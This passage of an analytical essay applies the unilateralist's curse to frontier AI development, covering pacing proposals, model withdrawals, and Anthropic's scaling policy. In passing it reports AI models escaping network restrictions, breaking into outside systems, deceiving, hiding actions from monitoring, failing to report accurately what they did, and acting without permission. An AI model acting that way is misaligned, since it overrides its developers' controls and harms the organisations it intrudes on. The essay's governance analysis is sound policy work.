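The calculations so far assume that the harm depends on the frontier. Some harms depend on a different quantity, and using that quantity instead can eliminate the curse or reverse its direction.

| What the harm depends on | Example | Effect of five independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| The highest level reached | A new system escapes its developer's control | The level is 1.16σ too high on average |
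| The total across developers | AI replaces jobs across the economy | The average level has no systematic error and a spread of 0.45σ |
| The lowest safety effort | Thieves steal a model's weights | The lowest effort is 1.16σ too low on average |

When the outcome depends on the total amount of scaling across developers, one developer's excess can offset another's restraint, so there is no curse in the usual sense. Shared errors may still do harm, because they lead all the developers to scale too far.

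The curse works in reverse for safety effort. Each developer estimates how much security is enough, and a thief who needs only one copy of a frontier model will look for the developer with the lowest estimate. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make theft harder. This protects Anthropic's weights, but the thief can still target any rival with an equally capable model and weaker security. A careless developer far behind the frontier matters less because its model is less useful to a thief. The risk of theft therefore depends on the weakest security among developers whose models are capable enough to be dangerous.

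How widely to release a model is a separate choice. In Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk says that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. That would limit misuse by customers, which depends on how many people can use a model. It would do little to prevent escape or theft, because the dangerous system would still exist inside the company.

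Anyone applying the continuous model should therefore name the harm before counting developers. For an escape, the relevant σ is the spread in how far developers think it is safe to go. For theft, it is the spread in how much security they think is enough, and the same developer could be cautious about how far to go but careless about security.

### What the pacing proposals would restrain

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, 2026). In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,224 signatures when thezvi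 quoted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,386 in a later version cited by Fudenberg and Koh.

The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Fortune (2026) also pointed out. Its signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's middle region is more hopeful, because a company there would willingly slow down if it expected its rival to do the same. Tools that let companies check on each other could therefore be enough to get both to slow down.

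The curse is a further reason to coordinate that would hold even without competitive pressure. Removing the profit motive would end the race in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the curse's 1.16σ effect would remain.

Amodei's September essay proposes pacing AI development without halting training or technical progress. He wants outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. A common limit could replace five separate choices of speed with one. This would reduce the expected loss from 1.8 to 1 even if the people who set the limit judge no better than a single developer, and to as little as 0.2 if they use all the developers' evidence.

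But a limit binds only those who accept it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. If countries set separate limits, the most permissive country with a capable developer becomes the free driver. Chinese developers currently lag behind American ones, which gives the American developers some room to slow down without being overtaken. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If that is right, a limit on the leader also lowers the level its followers reach.

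Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation in November, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to develop a more advanced one. Anthropic adopted its own wait, which Parekh's *AI* (2026) puts at only 14 days. The length of the wait is a continuous choice. If every developer sets its own, the shortest wait has the greatest influence on the frontier, so a voluntary rule that lets each company choose the length leaves most of the problem unsolved.

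The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 also shows why a developer's chosen speed is poor evidence of the speed it thinks best. A company may consider the longer wait right for everyone and still adopt the shorter one while its rivals adopt none. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all relevant parties joined. The answer would help separate the speed Amodei thinks best from his response to competition. He gives three reasons for calling a pause undesirable, and only one, the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first, depends on who else takes part.

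### When "how far" becomes "yes or no"

Some continuous choices lead to a yes-or-no choice. Before training starts, a developer can choose almost any amount of compute. Once the model exists, its capability is roughly fixed, and on the planned release date the developer has to decide whether to release it. If several developers have similar models ready and any one release would cause the harm, the simple formula applies again, with V\* as the value of releasing now rather than later. A developer can still delay for a month or limit access to a few customers, so the formula fits best when a partial release isn't possible, as when a developer publishes weights.

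A policy threshold has the same effect. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed an early version in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and a failed test triggers a coordinated pause. Amodei's November principles likewise include safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing. Under such a rule, the question is whether a particular model has passed the test, and nobody needs to estimate the best level of scaling.

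How much a threshold helps depends on who sets it and who decides whether a model meets it. If each developer sets its own, the most lenient threshold determines how far the frontier advances, and the continuous model still applies. If the threshold is common but each company judges its own model, each can still make an error, now in a yes-or-no decision. If five companies each have a model that falls short of the safety requirement by one σ, the simple model gives a 58% chance that at least one company wrongly clears its own. A single outside body that judged all five with one shared error would reduce this to 16%, but when it erred it would clear all five.

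Other proposals would limit AI systems' capability rather than the speed of scaling. UA.News reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded to Amodei's November essay by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams. Even with a yes-or-no rule like this ban, somebody has to judge, before the system exists, whether humans could control it. If developers make that judgment themselves, the one most confident that it can control the system will be the first to build it.

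## Which steps can be undone

A developer can sometimes undo a harmful step. Bostrom and colleagues explain that a milder form of the curse remains even then, because undoing the step uses up resources, harm may occur before anyone notices, and actors who disagree may waste effort repeatedly taking and reversing the step. They don't quantify these effects, but the effects are easy to add to the simple model.

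### What a withdrawal saves

Suppose that someone undoes a harmful step with probability r, after a fraction c of the harm has already happened. The world then suffers the full loss with probability 1 − r and only the fraction c with probability r. Compared with an irreversible step, this multiplies the expected loss by

(1 − r) + rc = 1 − r(1 − c)

Suppose five developers independently decide whether to take a step whose true value is V\* = −1, and the errors in their estimates of that value have a standard deviation of σ = 1. If the step is irreversible, the expected loss is 0.58. (This and the other calculated figures below are illustrations, not data.) If the step can be undone with probability r = 0.9, and undoing it still leaves a loss of c = 0.1 times the original harm, the expected loss falls to 0.11. That is less than the expected loss of 0.16 from a lone developer who can't undo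 the step. But if c is 0.2, the expected loss from the five developers is also 0.16.

A low multiplier requires a withdrawal that is both fast and reliable. The multiplier can't fall below c however reliable the withdrawal is, or below 1 − r however fast it is.

The size of c depends on how quickly the harm builds up compared with how quickly people react. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours after that. If the harm from an escape built up evenly over a year, that response would prevent almost all of it. If it built up evenly over three hours, 92% would have happened before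 the run was stopped.

### Who decides to withdraw

The developer that took the step is usually a poor judge of whether to undo it, because it started with the most favourable view. Suppose it has taken a step with V\* = −1 and then gets a second estimate that is independent and equally accurate. If it averages the two and withdraws when the average is below zero, it corrects its mistake 67% of the time. An outside body that used only the new estimate would correct it 84% of the time.

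The outside body would also withdraw a good step (V\* = +1) 16% of the time, compared with 3% for the developer. If any one of three such bodies could order a withdrawal, and their errors were independent, they would withdraw the good step 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this reversed form of the curse "spoiling". The power to order a withdrawal therefore works best when a single body holds it and also considers the developer's evidence.

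### A refusal can always be reconsidered

In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. As Bostrom and colleagues tell the story, he first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, believing that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Rotblat had been able to reverse his decision to stay silent, but once he had told his colleagues, he could not take the information back.

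The curse is worse for irreversible steps than the simple formula implies, because developers can reconsider a decision to wait but cannot undo the step once one of them takes it. If five developers each decide three times, with new independent errors each time, there are fifteen chances for a mistaken "yes". The chance that somebody takes a step with V\* = −1 then rises from 58% to 93%.

In practice, much of each developer's error probably persists from one decision to the next. The table shows how much this helps.

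| Share of each developer's error variance that persists | Chance of the harmful step over three decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Half | 86% |
| Four fifths | 77% |
| All | 58% |

Repeated decisions are still dangerous when four fifths of the error persists, because a small change of mind can push a developer over a threshold it was already close to. Better evidence reduces the danger more. If the errors are independent but σ halves before each new decision, the chance that a developer acts in at least one of the three decisions is 62%, and nearly all of that comes from the first.

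A refusal to release a model can be short, as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra fifty days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

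Releasing the new model was a different step, with its own V\*. The model had stricter limits on help with cyberattacks. But Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's safety documentation, the model left out obstacles more often when describing its work and showed more signs of recognising tests. OpenAI said it was investigating the omissions. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the step had become better or whether OpenAI only judged it more favourably the second time. OpenAI can still withdraw GPT-6.2 Astra, so a mistake here would be much less serious than one of Rotblat's kind.

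### Waiting for better evidence

When a step is irreversible, being able to decide later has value. If an irreversible step is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, taking it without knowing which is worth zero on average. An actor that waits until it knows gains 0.5 on average, because it takes the step only if it is good. Economists call this gain option value. If the step can be undone with r = 0.9 and c = 0.1, taking it without knowing is already worth 0.41, so waiting adds less than 0.1. Waiting would then not be worthwhile if the delay reduced the benefit by a fifth.

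Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this idea to a powerful new technology that may turn out to have many harmful uses. Each sector of the economy can adopt the technology at any time, but if disaster strikes, some sectors won't be able to switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. A sector should adopt only when

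gain from using the technology now > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and L is the loss from being stuck. If η were zero, each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. When adoption might be irreversible, the best path is to adopt gradually and speed up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. When the potential damage is large, a faster-improving technology eventually calls for slower adoption, because the damage grows with the technology's capability.

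In this model, society learns slowly, by watching time pass without a disaster. Suppose it starts with a 20% belief that a disaster is coming, and that such a disaster would take ten years on average. Ten quiet years lower that belief to 8%, but two quiet weeks lower it only to 19.9%. A short pause in AI development therefore achieves little unless someone uses it to run tests or repair safeguards.

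Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns equally fast however many sectors adopt. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that regulators may learn about harms mainly from real use. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption can be reversed. His argument supports publishing weights much less than it supports a limited release that the developer can withdraw, because regulators may learn about the harms of published weights too late to prevent them.

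When there are several developers, no single developer can preserve the option to wait. Suppose a safety test due next month will halve σ. Impatient developers decide now. If none of them takes the step, all five developers decide after the test, with new independent errors.

| Developers that wait for the test | Chance that somebody takes the harmful step (V\* = −1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62% |
| 1 | 55% |
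| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 11% |

The first developer to wait lowers the risk by 7 percentage points, and the last lowers it by 14. A developer's waiting reduces the risk most when all the others wait too, which is a reason to agree on a common waiting period.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) is more pessimistic. It models two players racing to deploy a system whose benefits go almost entirely to the winner, while a catastrophe would hit both whoever caused it. Waiting doesn't protect a player from its rival's mistake, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision, and both deploy too early. This result depends on a rival that will deploy if the player doesn't. In the table, by contrast, one developer's patience helps because the others may judge the step harmful and hold back. Tan also cites earlier work by Weeds in which competitors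 delay together when the uncertainty is great enough.

Anthropic once committed to pausing training, whatever its rivals did, if its models' capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company rolled back this commitment in February 2026, citing developers that would not pause.

### Sorting AI steps

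AI developers take some steps that they can reverse within hours and others that nobody can reverse at all.

| Step | What the developer can withdraw | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The model's access to tools, data and computers | Whatever the model has already done, and any stolen copies |
| Hosted access, where customers use a model on servers the developer controls | All customers' access | Past outputs and any attacks carried out with them |
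| Published weights | Its own download page | Copies on other people's machines |
| Published methods | Almost nothing | The method, though others can prepare defences |
| Knowledge that something is possible | Nothing | Rivals' confidence that their own attempts can succeed |

The clearest test of whether hosted access can be withdrawn came in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for a few trusted partners. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationalities in real time, so it cut everyone off the same day.

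In the formula, r is the chance of undoing the harm, and withdrawing a model does not always undo it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, and all eight that Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 hardly reduced this particular danger, and r was close to zero even though the withdrawal worked perfectly.

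The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and access returned on 1 July. The restored model had a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. One developer quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* complained of getting "a weaker version, for 2x the price". A group that runs coding tests claimed that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, though nobody has independently verified this. The model was released, recalled and restored within a month, which is close to the tug-of-war that Bostrom and colleagues describe.

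Withdrawing the model also met resistance. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow flaw didn't justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and warned that the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that AI developers eagerly awaited the model's return. A model with so many users is hard to withdraw in practice, even though switching it off is technically easy, so r probably falls as a product becomes popular.

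Stopping internal deployment disappoints fewer outside users, but it still costs money and delays research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each workload before letting it resume, and says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back the largest run until 28 August.

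The September escape led to a second pause, which lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Stopping the agents could not undo those intrusions. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A developer can't undo what it doesn't notice, so r for internal deployment can't exceed the chance of detection. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

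A few hours can be enough to make a release permanent once the weights are public. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM 2 and deleted it the same day because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft deleted its LLM because it didn't get a safety test* found that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it elsewhere. The case shows that r can be close to zero even when the developer changes its mind almost immediately. It isn't evidence of a harmful step, because nobody showed that the model was dangerous.

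Publishing a method is just as final, but others can sometimes reduce the harm. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that would let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions, which protect anyone who installs them even though the flaw is now public. Most dangerous discoveries, such as the airborne HIV in Bostrom and colleagues' example, have no such fix.

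A developer can reveal that something is possible without revealing anything else. If a company announces that its unreleased model has found a new kind of attack, rivals learn that searching for such attacks is worth their time. Later withdrawing the model doesn't undo this, so even hosted access is partly irreversible.

### What a pause leaves in place

OpenAI's pauses did not undo earlier steps. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products and smaller-scale training continued in August while the largest runs were on hold. Existing systems kept their capabilities, so the state risk remained. In the model, a pause in training is therefore a temporary refusal to take the next step and does not change r for the steps already taken.

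A developer that has stopped training can still change its next step. OpenAI resumed training in October with internet access blocked and after fixing weaknesses that its own test agents had found. Training under those conditions probably has a higher V\* than the training it stopped. A developer that resumes exactly what it was doing before has only given itself another chance to make the wrong decision.

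### When many reversible steps add up

Ten steps may be hard to undo together even if each is easy to undo alone. If each has an independent 90% chance of being reversible, the chance that all ten can be reversed is about 35%. If any one of them is enough to keep a dangerous capability in circulation, reversing the other nine achieves little.

The eight models in Anthropic's tests came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot, so at least three companies would have had to withdraw models to remove the capability to produce that one demonstration. Moonshot has also published the weights of other models in the same family, and nobody can take those weights back. Each new release can look harmless because earlier releases have already made its capabilities available.

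Anthropic used a comparison of this kind when it argued that its safeguards made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. The comparison is reasonable for a single release, because withdrawing one model can't remove a danger that the others would still pose. But if ten successive releases each raise the existing risk by 10%, the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high, even though no release looks much worse than the one before.

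Delay can have the same effect within a single step. In 1859, the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Someone could presumably have caught them in the first week, but not after they had spread across the country. An AI release may also become harder to undo as users come to depend on the model and rivals copy it. A developer that relies on being able to withdraw a model should therefore decide before release what evidence would make it do so, and estimate the date after which withdrawal would no longer work.

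## When the outcome depends on who takes the step

In the simple model, each step has the same true value whoever takes it. This assumption fits the disclosure of secrets, because an account of how the hydrogen bomb works is equally dangerous whichever magazine prints it. It also roughly fits the release of model weights, since anyone can run a copy out of the developer's reach. It doesn't fit an AI model that stays on its developer's servers, because the good and harm it does depend on how that developer built it, secures it and lets people use it.

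### Why developers differ

In his November essay, Amodei argues that developers' choices change the odds of an AI disaster, so the common picture of AI as a throw of dice with fixed odds is wrong. Whether someone can use a model to attack computers or build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. The risk of people losing control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what the model is doing internally, and whether the developer would hold the model back if something looked wrong.

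Security matters because a thief may use a model for very different purposes than its developer would. If a model does one unit of good when its developer uses it and a thief's copy would do five units of harm, a 20% chance of theft cancels the benefit. The security a developer needs depends on who is likely to steal the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights.

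Developers also differ in what they intend to do with a model. A developer that gives a model with strong hacking skills only to teams repairing software will probably do less harm than one that sells it to everybody. Some developers also answer to people who can correct them. The US government could make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 within hours, but it has no such power over a company that runs its models in China. This accountability helps only if the government judges well and also wants what is good for people in other countries.

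### A separate value for each developer

To include these differences, we can replace V\* with a separate true value for each developer, V₁ for the first, V₂ for the second and so on. The chance that at least one of them proceeds becomes

P = 1 − F(−V₁) × F(−V₂) × … × F(−V_N)

Suppose five developers' releases have true values of 0, −0.5, −1, −1.5 and −2, and their errors are independent with σ = 1. The average value is still −1. Each developer now releases its own model, so several can do harm, and the expected loss in the table is the total across all of them. These figures and the other calculations below are illustrative.

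| Five developers | Chance that at least one releases | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|
| All the releases have a value of −1 | 58% | 0.79 |
| The values range from 0 to −2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| All the values are −1, but the developers believe they range from 0 to −2 | 73% | 1.06 |

Real differences in how harmful the models are make a release more likely but reduce the expected loss, because the developers with the least harmful models are the most likely to go ahead. Imagined differences more than double the loss but lead to exactly the same behaviour, so someone who sees only which developers proceed can't tell the two cases apart.

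When the value of a release depends on who makes it, banning everyone also gives up the benefit of the good releases. Suppose four developers' releases each have a value of −1 and the fifth's has a value of +1. If all five decide for themselves, the expected total is +0.21. Banning all five reduces it to zero, while letting only the fifth decide raises it to +0.84.

Picking the wrong developer is also harmful. Bostrom and colleagues note that in the simple model, any arbitrary rule about who decides, such as leaving it to the tallest person, would lift the curse. In this example, though, choosing one developer at random gives an expected total of only +0.04, which is worse than leaving all five free to act.

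### What a majority is voting on

Suppose each of five developers thinks that its own release would do good and that any other developer's would do harm. If a regulator asks each developer whether its own release would do good, all five say yes, but if it asks all five about any one developer's release, four say no. The same opinions can therefore support approving every release or rejecting every release, so "the majority thinks it harmful" means little unless we know whose release the majority was judging.

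A rival's restraint also becomes harder to interpret, because the rival may think that a model of this kind is dangerous in anyone's hands, or only that the safeguards it has built itself aren't ready. Auction theorists make a similar distinction. The winner's curse applies to bidders for an oil field because they are all estimating the same quantity of oil. Bidders for a painting may like it to different degrees, and then the highest bidder hasn't made a mistake.

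A developer should therefore raise its threshold for acting most when it is unsure about something that is the same for every developer, such as how much a new capability would help attackers. It has less reason to do so when it is unsure about its own safeguards, which its rivals haven't seen.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

Several companies have argued that a careful developer should stay at the frontier because a less careful one would otherwise take its place. Anthropic didn't always give this argument so much weight. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the later change, points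 out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily get a different impression, and that this was Anthropic's fault.

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer study how to make AI safe. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

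*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, mentions another justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A strict commitment can therefore distort the capability estimate it depends on.

Tan attributes similar reasoning to the heads of three companies, including Anthropic. In his paraphrase, Amodei wanted Anthropic at the frontier to gain leverage over the industry's safety standards, Elon Musk founded xAI to counter what he saw as the misaligned systems of OpenAI and Google, and Sam Altman presented American-led AI as a hedge against authoritarian alternatives. These claims don't strictly contradict one another, since each compares the speaker with different rivals, but they suggest that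 almost any developer can find someone it trusts less than itself.

### When Anthropic would pause

Most of the policy's commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing. They apply to "highly capable" models, which either could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In the second case, the pace of progress would roughly double, probably because AI is automating the research.

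| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk |
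| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Anything else | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" one |

The last row covers the case people worry about most, in which a less careful competitor is close behind. It also covers every case where Anthropic can't tell how close or how careful its competitors are. Suppose two developers with highly capable models both follow this policy, and only one can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. The other must delay until it matches its rival's risk reduction, but only if it has strong evidence of what its rival has achieved. Inspections that both trusted could supply that evidence, which would raise the standard the weaker developer must meet. If neither could make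 that argument, inspections alone wouldn't oblige either to pause.

Anthropic judges whether its own lead is significant, but the policy places some checks on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway. If Anthropic relies partly on that argument when industry-wide risk is high, its published risk report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The extra approvals help less if everyone relies on the same staff analysis, because they will then share its errors.

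The commitments set a minimum. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In November, it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed its next training run, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described the training delay as proactive and not a response to a safety or security risk. So a company that makes only conditional promises may still hold back alone, but its rivals can't rely on it to do so.

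### If every developer overrates itself

The argument for staying at the frontier requires a developer to judge how it compares with others. Suppose five developers' releases all have a value of −1, and each developer rates its release 0.5 too high on average because it overrates its own safeguards. This bias raises the chance that at least one goes ahead from 58% to 84%.

This is the same increase that a shared bias of 0.5 produces, but self-favouring bias is easier to detect because a developer's rivals will rate its releases lower than it does. Developers that are all too optimistic about AI in general will overrate one another's releases as well. A developer deciding on its own harmful release goes ahead 31% of the time. If the decision depended instead on the average of its four rivals' independent and unbiased estimates, the harmful release would go ahead only 2% of the time.

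Real rivals may gain from stopping a competitor, so their estimates would probably err in the other direction. If they rated releases 0.5 too low, they would almost never approve a harmful one but would block a beneficial one (with a value of +1) 16% of the time. An outside evaluator with no stake in either company would be a better judge, especially if it could compare the two developers' safety evidence without knowing whose was whose. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company. But it requires an outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves important information out of the public version, or when the trust asks for one.

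The size of developers' self-favouring bias is unknown. People commonly rate themselves as better than average at familiar tasks such as driving, and Kim and colleagues found that AI models used as judges tend to overrate other models from their own company. Neither finding shows how far a board misjudges its own company's safeguards. A bias of 0.5 is an assumption, but it does not seem too large for a company that chose to build frontier AI because it expected to do so more safely than others.

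Independent tests in 2026 support the claim that developers differ. iAfrica reported that an independent tracker found wide safety gaps between AI models, and The Next Web concluded that open-weight models have caught up with the frontier on capability but not on safety. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern.

This evidence is weaker for comparing the leading companies with each other. The incidents in Irregular's tests involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a reputation for care made little difference. A model's refusals also don't show how well its developer protects the weights or supervises the model inside the company, so the developer with the best refusal record may not have the highest V.

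### Why fear of disaster can speed a developer up

Trusting oneself more than one's rival can reverse the effect of fear. In Tan's basic model of two players racing to deploy, the size of the shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision. This changes when a player thinks its own system is more likely to be safe. Let p be the chance that the player's own system is safe, q the chance that its rival's is, W the prize for deploying first, I the cost of deploying and D each player's loss from a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is better than letting the rival do so by

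p × W − I + D × (p − q)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is the benefit the player sees in replacing the rival's system with its own safer one. If p is greater than q, the premium grows with D, so a player that fears a worse catastrophe will deploy for a smaller prize.

Suppose deploying costs 10, and a player thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%. If a catastrophe would cause no loss, the player needs a prize of 11.1 to go first. If the loss would be 50, a prize of 5.6 is enough, and if it would be 100, the player would go first without a prize. This greater willingness to go first has little to do with profit. In Tan's model, sharing the prize equally removes the reason to race between players that trust each other equally, but the saviour premium would remain.

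The same logic applies to sales in which the harm depends on who buys. Economists call such harms identity-dependent externalities, and they make the amount a buyer will pay depend on who would otherwise get the item. Suppose a weapon is worth 2 to a country that would lose 5 if a hostile neighbour got it and 1 if a friendly one did. The country would pay up to 7 for the weapon if the hostile neighbour would otherwise get it, up to 3 if the friendly one would, and only 2 if the seller would keep it.

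Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't, which corresponds to a sale that is certain to happen. If there is only a chance r that the rival deploys, a greater feared loss speeds the player up only when

r > (1 − p) / (1 − q)

The probability that the rival would go ahead anyway, r, must exceed the player's risk divided by the rival's. If the player's risk is 10% and the rival's is 20%, r must be above 50%. If the player's risk is 15% and the rival's is still 20%, r must be above 75%. A developer that is only slightly safer than its rival therefore needs to be nearly certain that the rival would go ahead. This is a useful test of the argument for staying at the frontier, because a company making that argument must state both how much safer it is and how likely its rival is to act.

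The saviour premium is better understood as a different effect from the unilateralist's curse, although Tan says that it formalises the curse. Accurate estimates would remove the curse, but the saviour premium can exist even when both players know the true risks exactly. In that case, going first does reduce the danger if the rival really would deploy. In the simple model, a more harmful step is also less likely to go ahead, whereas greater harm (a larger D) makes Tan's player more willing to deploy.

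The curse applies when developers misjudge which of them is safer. If each of two developers believes it is the safer one, at least one is wrong. The developer that most exaggerates its own advantage will feel the strongest duty to go first, just as the developer with the highest estimate takes the step in the simple model. Tan describes actors who each think that only they can be trusted, which fits this case, but his formula doesn't require anyone to be mistaken.

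### Separate systems, separate chances of disaster

Tan's model ends when the first player deploys. Frontier developers each build their own systems, so one company's release doesn't prevent another company's system from causing a disaster. If five systems each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

This involves no estimation error, though it can resemble the curse because the danger again grows with the number of developers. All five could know that each system's risk is exactly 5% and agree that the benefits justify it. Pooling their estimates would leave the total risk at 23%. Only fewer or safer systems would reduce it, and five systems would each need a risk of about 1% to bring the total down to 5%.

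The total risk of 23% again assumes that the five systems fail independently. If the same hidden flaw would make them all fail together, the total risk is only 5%. If the underlying causes of disaster have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 17%. Developers that use similar training methods may therefore face less total risk, but more of that risk comes from several systems failing at once.

When the risks are separate, each developer can also honestly claim to add little danger. If five systems each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, removing one lowers the total risk by four percentage points, from 23% to 19%. If each has a 50% chance, removing one lowers the total by only three points, from 97% to 94%. A developer's argument that it adds little risk can therefore look stronger when the industry as a whole is more dangerous. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge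 when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk.

It also matters which developer stops. One system with a 20% risk and four with 1% each give almost the same total risk as five at 5%. In the first case, the total falls from 23% to 4% if the riskiest developer stops, but by less than one percentage point if one of the careful developers does. A pause by a careful developer may therefore do little directly to reduce the total.

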